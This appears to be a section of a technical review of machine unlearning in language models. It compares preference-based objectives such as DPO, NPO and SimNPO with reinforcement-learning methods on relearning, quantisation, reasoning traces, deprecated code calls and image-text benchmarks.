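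How much knowledge returns depends on the data. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that knowledge returned with every gradient-based method it tested, but only by 0.06 to 0.07 on its own measure. Hu and colleagues found that quantisation alone recovered few of the private details they tested. The optimiser also matters. For NPO on MUSE News, *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) replaced Adam with a hybrid optimiser that relies only partly on exact gradients. The model forgot about as well and better resisted both quantisation and further training.

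### Further training

In relearning tests, researchers fine-tune an unlearned model on a little data and check whether the rest of the forgotten material returns. Fan and colleagues retrained their unlearned TOFU models on a fifth of the 5% forget set for up to three epochs. SimNPO kept a higher forget quality than NPO throughout and lost it more slowly. NPO did worst when the researchers retrained it on the shortest answers, which fits their earlier finding that it forgets short answers less well. On MUSE News, *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that a little over 100 steps on part of the forget set could reverse NPO's forgetting.

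Fine-tuning on other data can also bring the knowledge back. Fan, Wang and colleagues compared 12 unlearning methods on hazardous biology and scored how much knowledge returned after different kinds of fine-tuning.

| Later change to the model | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the forgotten subject | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Training on school mathematics | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Training on sentence-pair inference | 0.70 | 0.35 |
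| Training on film-review sentiment | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 0.36 | 0.29 |

For NPO, training on pairs of unrelated sentences brought back as much knowledge as training on the forgotten subject. Such data could hardly teach a model biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. A company could accidentally reverse its own unlearning by fine-tuning the model for another job.

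One explanation is that NPO leaves the model where small changes to the weights sharply reduce the loss on the forgotten data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a remedy that trains the model to stay unlearned when its weights shift slightly, and reports that it matches a defence that needs much more computation. However, *Dual-Space Smoothness* reports that a model trained with NPO and this remedy collapsed during relearning.

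A higher ROUGE score after relearning does not always mean that knowledge has returned. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), NPO's ROUGE on TOFU's 10% forget set was 0.25 after relearning on one example, 0.34 after ten and 0.36 after a hundred. The one-billion-parameter model may only have relearned the style of such answers, since even seven-billion-parameter models retrained without the forget set score about 0.4 on TOFU.

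Putting a retrained model through the same training would separate the two effects. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) does this and warns that a failed attack does not prove robustness. No model recovered anything with one common optimiser, and every model broke down with another. Relearning was strong only when it used the forgotten examples themselves.

*Sleeping Secrets* (October 2026) reported that further training recovered almost nothing from two GPT-2 Medium models unlearned with NPO. The researchers caution that they tested only one small model, GPT-2 Medium, and one unlearning method.

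The quantisation and relearning results above are for NPO, SimNPO and methods outside the preference family. Neither the main experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues nor the relearning test by Fan and colleagues included DPO or KTO. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* quantised and retrained models, including some trained with DPO, but to compare metrics rather than methods. KTO seems to be untested. DPO with refusals would probably do badly, since it leaves the old answers likely and further training only has to weaken the refusal.

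### When withholding is enough

Whether the knowledge is removed or only withheld matters little to a developer who just wants a hosted chatbot to stop quoting a novel or discussing a private person. Users see only text and cannot inspect or retrain the model, so it is enough that the model reliably declines, even when they rephrase the question. Refusals may even be preferable to deeper removal if they do less damage to related knowledge. The developer should still run the tests on the quantised model that users will talk to, and repeat them after any later fine-tuning.

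Legal erasure requires more than withholding. Hu and colleagues read the European data protection regulation (GDPR) as requiring developers to erase a person's data from a machine learning system on request. How courts will apply that to model weights is a separate question, but if an auditor can read someone's birth year almost exactly from a model, it has clearly not been erased.

It also fails for models whose weights anyone can download. Other people will routinely quantise and fine-tune these models, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies if hazardous knowledge returns. On current evidence, it would be reckless to release a model openly based on a refusal score, and relying on a low probability for the old answers would not be much better.

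## Do the results hold for reasoning models, code and other tasks?

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can leave a fact out of its answer but still state it in the reasoning. TOFU's short questions and answers cannot be used to detect this. They also do not show how preference objectives behave on images or on code, where a correct replacement for the unwanted output often exists.

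### Refusals that follow the reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce a chain of thought $c$ and then an answer $a$. The log-probability of the whole output to question $q$ is a sum of two terms:

$$\log\pi_\theta(c,a|q) = \log\pi_\theta(c|q) + \log\pi_\theta(a|q,c)$$

If a developer replaces the answer with "I don't know" and trains only on the answer's tokens, the loss contains only the second term. The model then learns to refuse after reasoning that already states the fact, and the loss does not directly make that reasoning less likely.

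DPO would have the same problem if the preferred and dispreferred outputs shared their reasoning. The reasoning adds the same amount to both log-ratios, so it cancels out of the margin and gets no gradient. NPO on the whole output would lower the probability of the reasoning, but its gradient weight would shrink early. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 320 tokens, the weight falls to 0.036 once each token has lost about 12% of its probability, and a drop that small would rarely change what the model writes.

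Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added reasoning to TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in the style of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about real authors. In one example, an invented novelist's Northern Star Award appears several times in the reasoning before it appears in the answer. Yoon et al. then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model on this data and applied unlearning to it.

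Their "preference optimization" is TOFU's method of that name, which is supervised training on refusals with a retain loss. They did not test DPO or NPO. They compared three kinds of refusal. Answer IDK changes only the answer, Direct IDK also replaces the reasoning with a short refusal, and Reasoned IDK instead replaces the reasoning with hesitant reasoning that reaches no conclusion.

Higher scores in the table mean more forgetting. To score the reasoning, Yoon and colleagues match each original step to the most similar new step, because a model may keep its steps but reorder them. GPT-4o also rates how much of the fact remains.

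| Task | Refusal | Utility | Forgetting in the answer | Forgetting in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Answer IDK | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1% | Direct IDK | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 1% | Reasoned IDK | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 5% | Answer IDK | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.004 |
| 5% | Direct IDK | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 5% | Reasoned IDK | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10% | Answer IDK | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.005 |
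| 10% | Direct IDK | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10% | Reasoned IDK | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

On the 1% task, a test of the answers alone would have rated Answer IDK a success, although the reasoning had barely changed.

Yoon and colleagues favour Reasoned IDK, which had the best average of the three scores on every task. But it led by only 0.002 on the 5% task and had the lowest utility on every task. They report each run at the last epoch with a utility of at least 0.6. Reasoned IDK reached that point after one or two epochs and the other refusals after two to five, so it seems to damage the model faster. Because of this rule, the table also can't show whether longer training would have led to excessive ignorance. Forgetting was weaker on the larger tasks, perhaps partly because the learning rate was five times lower.

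Skipping the reasoning can also bring a forgotten answer back. When Yoon and colleagues forced a model trained with Direct IDK to leave its reasoning empty, it gave answers close to the old ones, although it had seemed to forget them completely in normal use. Perhaps the model had learned to refuse in its reasoning, so it went back to answering when the reasoning was empty. But the claim of complete forgetting is hard to reconcile with the answer score of 0.34 for the same epoch.

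### Code with an outdated function call

Maintainers of software libraries sometimes deprecate a function, meaning they advise programmers to stop using it and usually name a replacement. Code models trained on old programs keep suggesting the deprecated function. The replacement would be a natural preferred response for DPO, but the largest comparison of methods did not use it.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, built a benchmark from 145 deprecated functions in eight Python libraries. They kept a piece of unfinished code only if the tested model produced the deprecated call in at least one of five completions. Their DPO baseline trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the deprecated code, which is an odd response when the task is to complete a function. They argue against prescribing the new call because unfinished code often has several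 reasonable continuations.

The table shows their results on code held out from unlearning, averaged over three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Method | Completions with the old call | Completions with the new call | Similarity to earlier output on unrelated code | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 30.8% | 17.1% | 100 | 47.0% |
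| DPO with refusals | 11.0% | 23.2% | 92.4 | 43.5% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 23.8% | 94.2 | 48.2% |
| SimNPO | 3.7% | 7.8% | 63.2 | 38.8% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 3.7% | 23.5% | 88.8 | 46.8% |

DPO did not make the models refuse to write code, and it suppressed the old call better than its results on TOFU would suggest. Different starting probabilities may explain the better suppression. TOFU's memorised answers have token probabilities near 0.99, so DPO's early updates hardly lower them. Here the old call appeared in under a third of completions, so DPO's gradient would be substantial from the first step.

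SimNPO removed most of the old calls but did by far the most damage of the three preference methods. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 for all three, which probably matters more than the choice of objective. Suppose unlearning lowers the average token probability of a 20-token completion from 0.9 to 0.5. NPO's log-ratio is then about −12 and its weight about 0.00002, so training on that completion effectively stops. SimNPO divides by length, so its weight (apart from a constant factor) only falls from 0.95 to 0.67.

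Liu and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent with a retain loss gives the best balance, but they describe only one other method, which has a KL penalty, as using retain data. NPO with a retain loss and a smaller $\beta$ would be a fairer comparison. Most of the code around an unwanted call is worth keeping, like the shared facts in DUSK, so a method without a retain loss is at a serious disadvantage.

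Results also varied widely between libraries, which the averages don't show. On one model, DPO reduced the share of completions containing the old call from about 35% to 23% for SciPy, but to 5% for TensorFlow. DPO was also the slowest of the eight methods. It took 11.7 hours and used 25.9 GB of memory on average, while SimNPO took 4.5 hours and used less than 14 GB, partly because it has no reference model.

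Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, do use the new call as the preferred response. Their loss compares code with the new call, $y^+$, and code with the old one, $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x) - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)\Big)$$

Like the answer preservation loss, it uses no reference model. Tran and colleagues add it to SimNPO or to PROD, which moves probability from the old tokens to the rest of the vocabulary. These are their forget-set results for PROD on StarCoder2, a three-billion-parameter model.

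| Method | Old call | New call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.4% | 7.2% | 35.4% |
| PROD | 11.7% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
| PROD with the preference for the new call | 4.2% | 51.6% | 44.2% |

With SimNPO alone, which only suppresses the old call, the models mostly switched to something other than the recommended call. Adding a preference for the recommended call nearly tripled its use and reduced the old call further. It also preserved slightly more general ability. Averaged over four models, the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt fell from 28.6% to 24.7% with SimNPO alone, and to 26.0% with the added preference.

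Tran and colleagues did not include a baseline trained only on the new code, so ordinary learning of the new call may account for much of the gain. Promoting one replacement too strongly can also damage general coding ability. Liu and colleagues tested a model-editing method that raised use of the new call on their forget set from 16% to 68%, but HumanEval scores dropped by about 90%.

### Images and text together

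*CLEAR* adds 3,770 captioned pictures of TOFU's 200 invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that takes images and text as input, then trained it to forget 20 of the authors. Each score below is a harmonic mean of ROUGE, the probability of the correct answer and a rescaled truth ratio. The forget-set score, which should be low, is listed before the retain-set score, which should be high.

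| Model | Main comparison | Unlearning text only | Unlearning images only | Unlearning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.35 / 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Retrained | 0.19 / 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Supervised training on refusals | 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.33 / 0.46 |
| DPO | 0.22 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.23 / 0.49 | 0.28 / 0.47 |
| NPO | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 0.51 | 0.24 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

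The main comparison also covers both text and images, so its scores should match the last column, but they don't, and some differ widely. For gradient ascent with a retain loss, the retain-set score is 0.00 in one table and 0.51 in the other. Small gaps between methods are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

In both sets of results, NPO ruined performance on the retain set when it was used to forget text and images together, while DPO came fairly close to the retrained model. This is nearly the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found on TOFU. DPO's unusual reference model, already trained to refuse, may have helped. All the methods also used the same hyperparameters, which may have suited NPO badly.

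Unlearning an author from text alone did not unlearn the author from images. DPO's forget-set score rose to 0.42 after text-only unlearning.

CLEAR's version of forget quality does not help rank the methods. It is one minus a distance between truth-ratio distributions, with no p-value, and the model scores 0.85 before unlearning and 0.84 after unlearning with DPO.

### Rewards in place of fixed pairs

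DPO trains on responses that the developer collected in advance. If the model starts to paraphrase the old answer, the loss does not change, because no training pair contains the paraphrase. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the current model produces, so it can penalise wordings nobody anticipated.

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) introduced a method of this kind, PURGE, in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The model samples several answers to each question. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it avoids a list of about 50 terms connected with the target, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The three permitted answers each get an advantage of 0.58, which makes them more likely,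 and the forbidden one gets −1.73. If all four earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) criticises this reward because it gives no credit for partial progress.

PURGE also has a KL penalty, like the problem DPO is derived from. With a small $\beta$, the best solution makes forbidden answers very unlikely and keeps the permitted ones in their original proportions, although real training doesn't fully reach this solution.

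PURGE samples only questions about the target, so its KL penalty preserves answers to other questions no better than DPO's does. Zaradoukas and colleagues prove that the change in utility is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, but this bound ensures that utility changes little on the retain set only if the KL divergence is small on retain-set questions.

Zaradoukas and colleagues tested PURGE on RWKU's famous people with a 3.8-billion-parameter model and default settings for the baselines. Recall on questions about the forgotten person fell from 0.52 to 0.42 with PURGE and to 0.26 with NPO, and stayed at 0.52 with DPO. The score on neighbour questions fell from 0.54 to 0.53 with PURGE and to 0.46 with NPO. PURGE forgot less than NPO but needed about a twentieth of the training text. They acknowledge that PURGE may only suppress the listed words.

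A reward can also target wrong refusals, as the answer preservation loss does. *RULE* (2025) first trains the model to refuse forget-set questions, then rewards refusals there and penalises them on similar questions about other subjects. The KL penalty in this second stage keeps the model close to its state after refusal training. The model may already refuse too much at that point, so the reward has to correct this. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) compares rewards that use the same refusal detector but differ in whether they reward or penalise refusals, and shows how much this design choice matters.

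Pang and colleagues compared their replay method, ReRULE, with preference baselines on TOFU's 1% task. ReRULE stores groups of answers that earned low rewards early in RULE's second stage and trains on them again later.

| Model | Forget quality | Utility | ROUGE, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| DPO+RT | 0.007 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
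| NPO+RT | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| RULE | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| ReRULE | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

ReRULE passes the forget-quality test and the two baselines fail it, with little difference in utility. But the baselines are unusually weak. Zhang and colleagues reported nearly perfect forget quality for NPO+RT on this task, and Qin and colleagues measured 0.27 for DPO+RT, which is higher than ReRULE's score. Replay itself did not improve the results on this task.

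The results on harder benchmarks are more persuasive, although they include no DPO baseline. In the table, the forgetting score for RWKU is ROUGE on questions about the forgotten people, and for MUSE Books it is the score on questions about the forgotten books. Lower is better for both.

| Method | RWKU, forgetting | RWKU, neighbour questions | MUSE Books, forgetting | MUSE Books, knowledge kept |
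|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| NPO+RT | 46.3 | 76.5 | 32.5 | 62.4 |
| NPO with a retain KL | 45.4 | 77.6 | 45.4 | 67.3 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 73.7 | 1.4 | 46.3 |
| ReRULE | 24.2 | 74.1 | 1.4 | 56.2 |

ReRULE suppressed far more than NPO did on both benchmarks, using 12% or less of the forget data. It had a modest loss on RWKU and a larger one on MUSE Books. Because ReRULE trains the model to refuse, we can't conclude from these scores that the knowledge is gone.

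Pang and colleagues compare ReRULE's training time only with RULE's. ReRULE took 2.0 hours on four GPUs for TOFU's 1% task, compared with 1.8 for RULE. On RWKU, it took 22.3 hours, compared with 21.2 for RULE. Reinforcement learning almost certainly takes more compute than DPO or NPO, despite using less data, because it has to generate answers during training and they do not.

### Findings that recur outside TOFU

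Training a model on refusals often doesn't remove the fact it is meant to forget. Yoon and colleagues found such facts in the model's reasoning, and in earlier experiments they appeared in completed biographies and private details.

Excessive ignorance is less consistent. It appeared with both real people and invented authors, but DPO did not cause it in the code models or in CLEAR. The similarity between forget and retain questions cannot fully explain when it appears, because CLEAR uses TOFU's invented authors. Training settings and the choice of reference model probably matter as much.

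The loss of utility on larger forget sets recurs across models. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) tested four model families and found that baselines including NPO and SimNPO matched its method's forgetting on large forget sets only when utility collapsed. But that experiment also used TOFU.

The objectives rank differently across benchmarks and tasks. NPO forgot more than DPO on RWKU but slightly less on code, and on CLEAR it destroyed what DPO preserved. SimNPO did better than NPO on TOFU and MUSE but caused more damage on code. AltPO has so far been shown to forget without losing utility only on TOFU. KTO has also been tested as an unlearning objective almost entirely on TOFU, so its behaviour on code, images or written reasoning is unknown.
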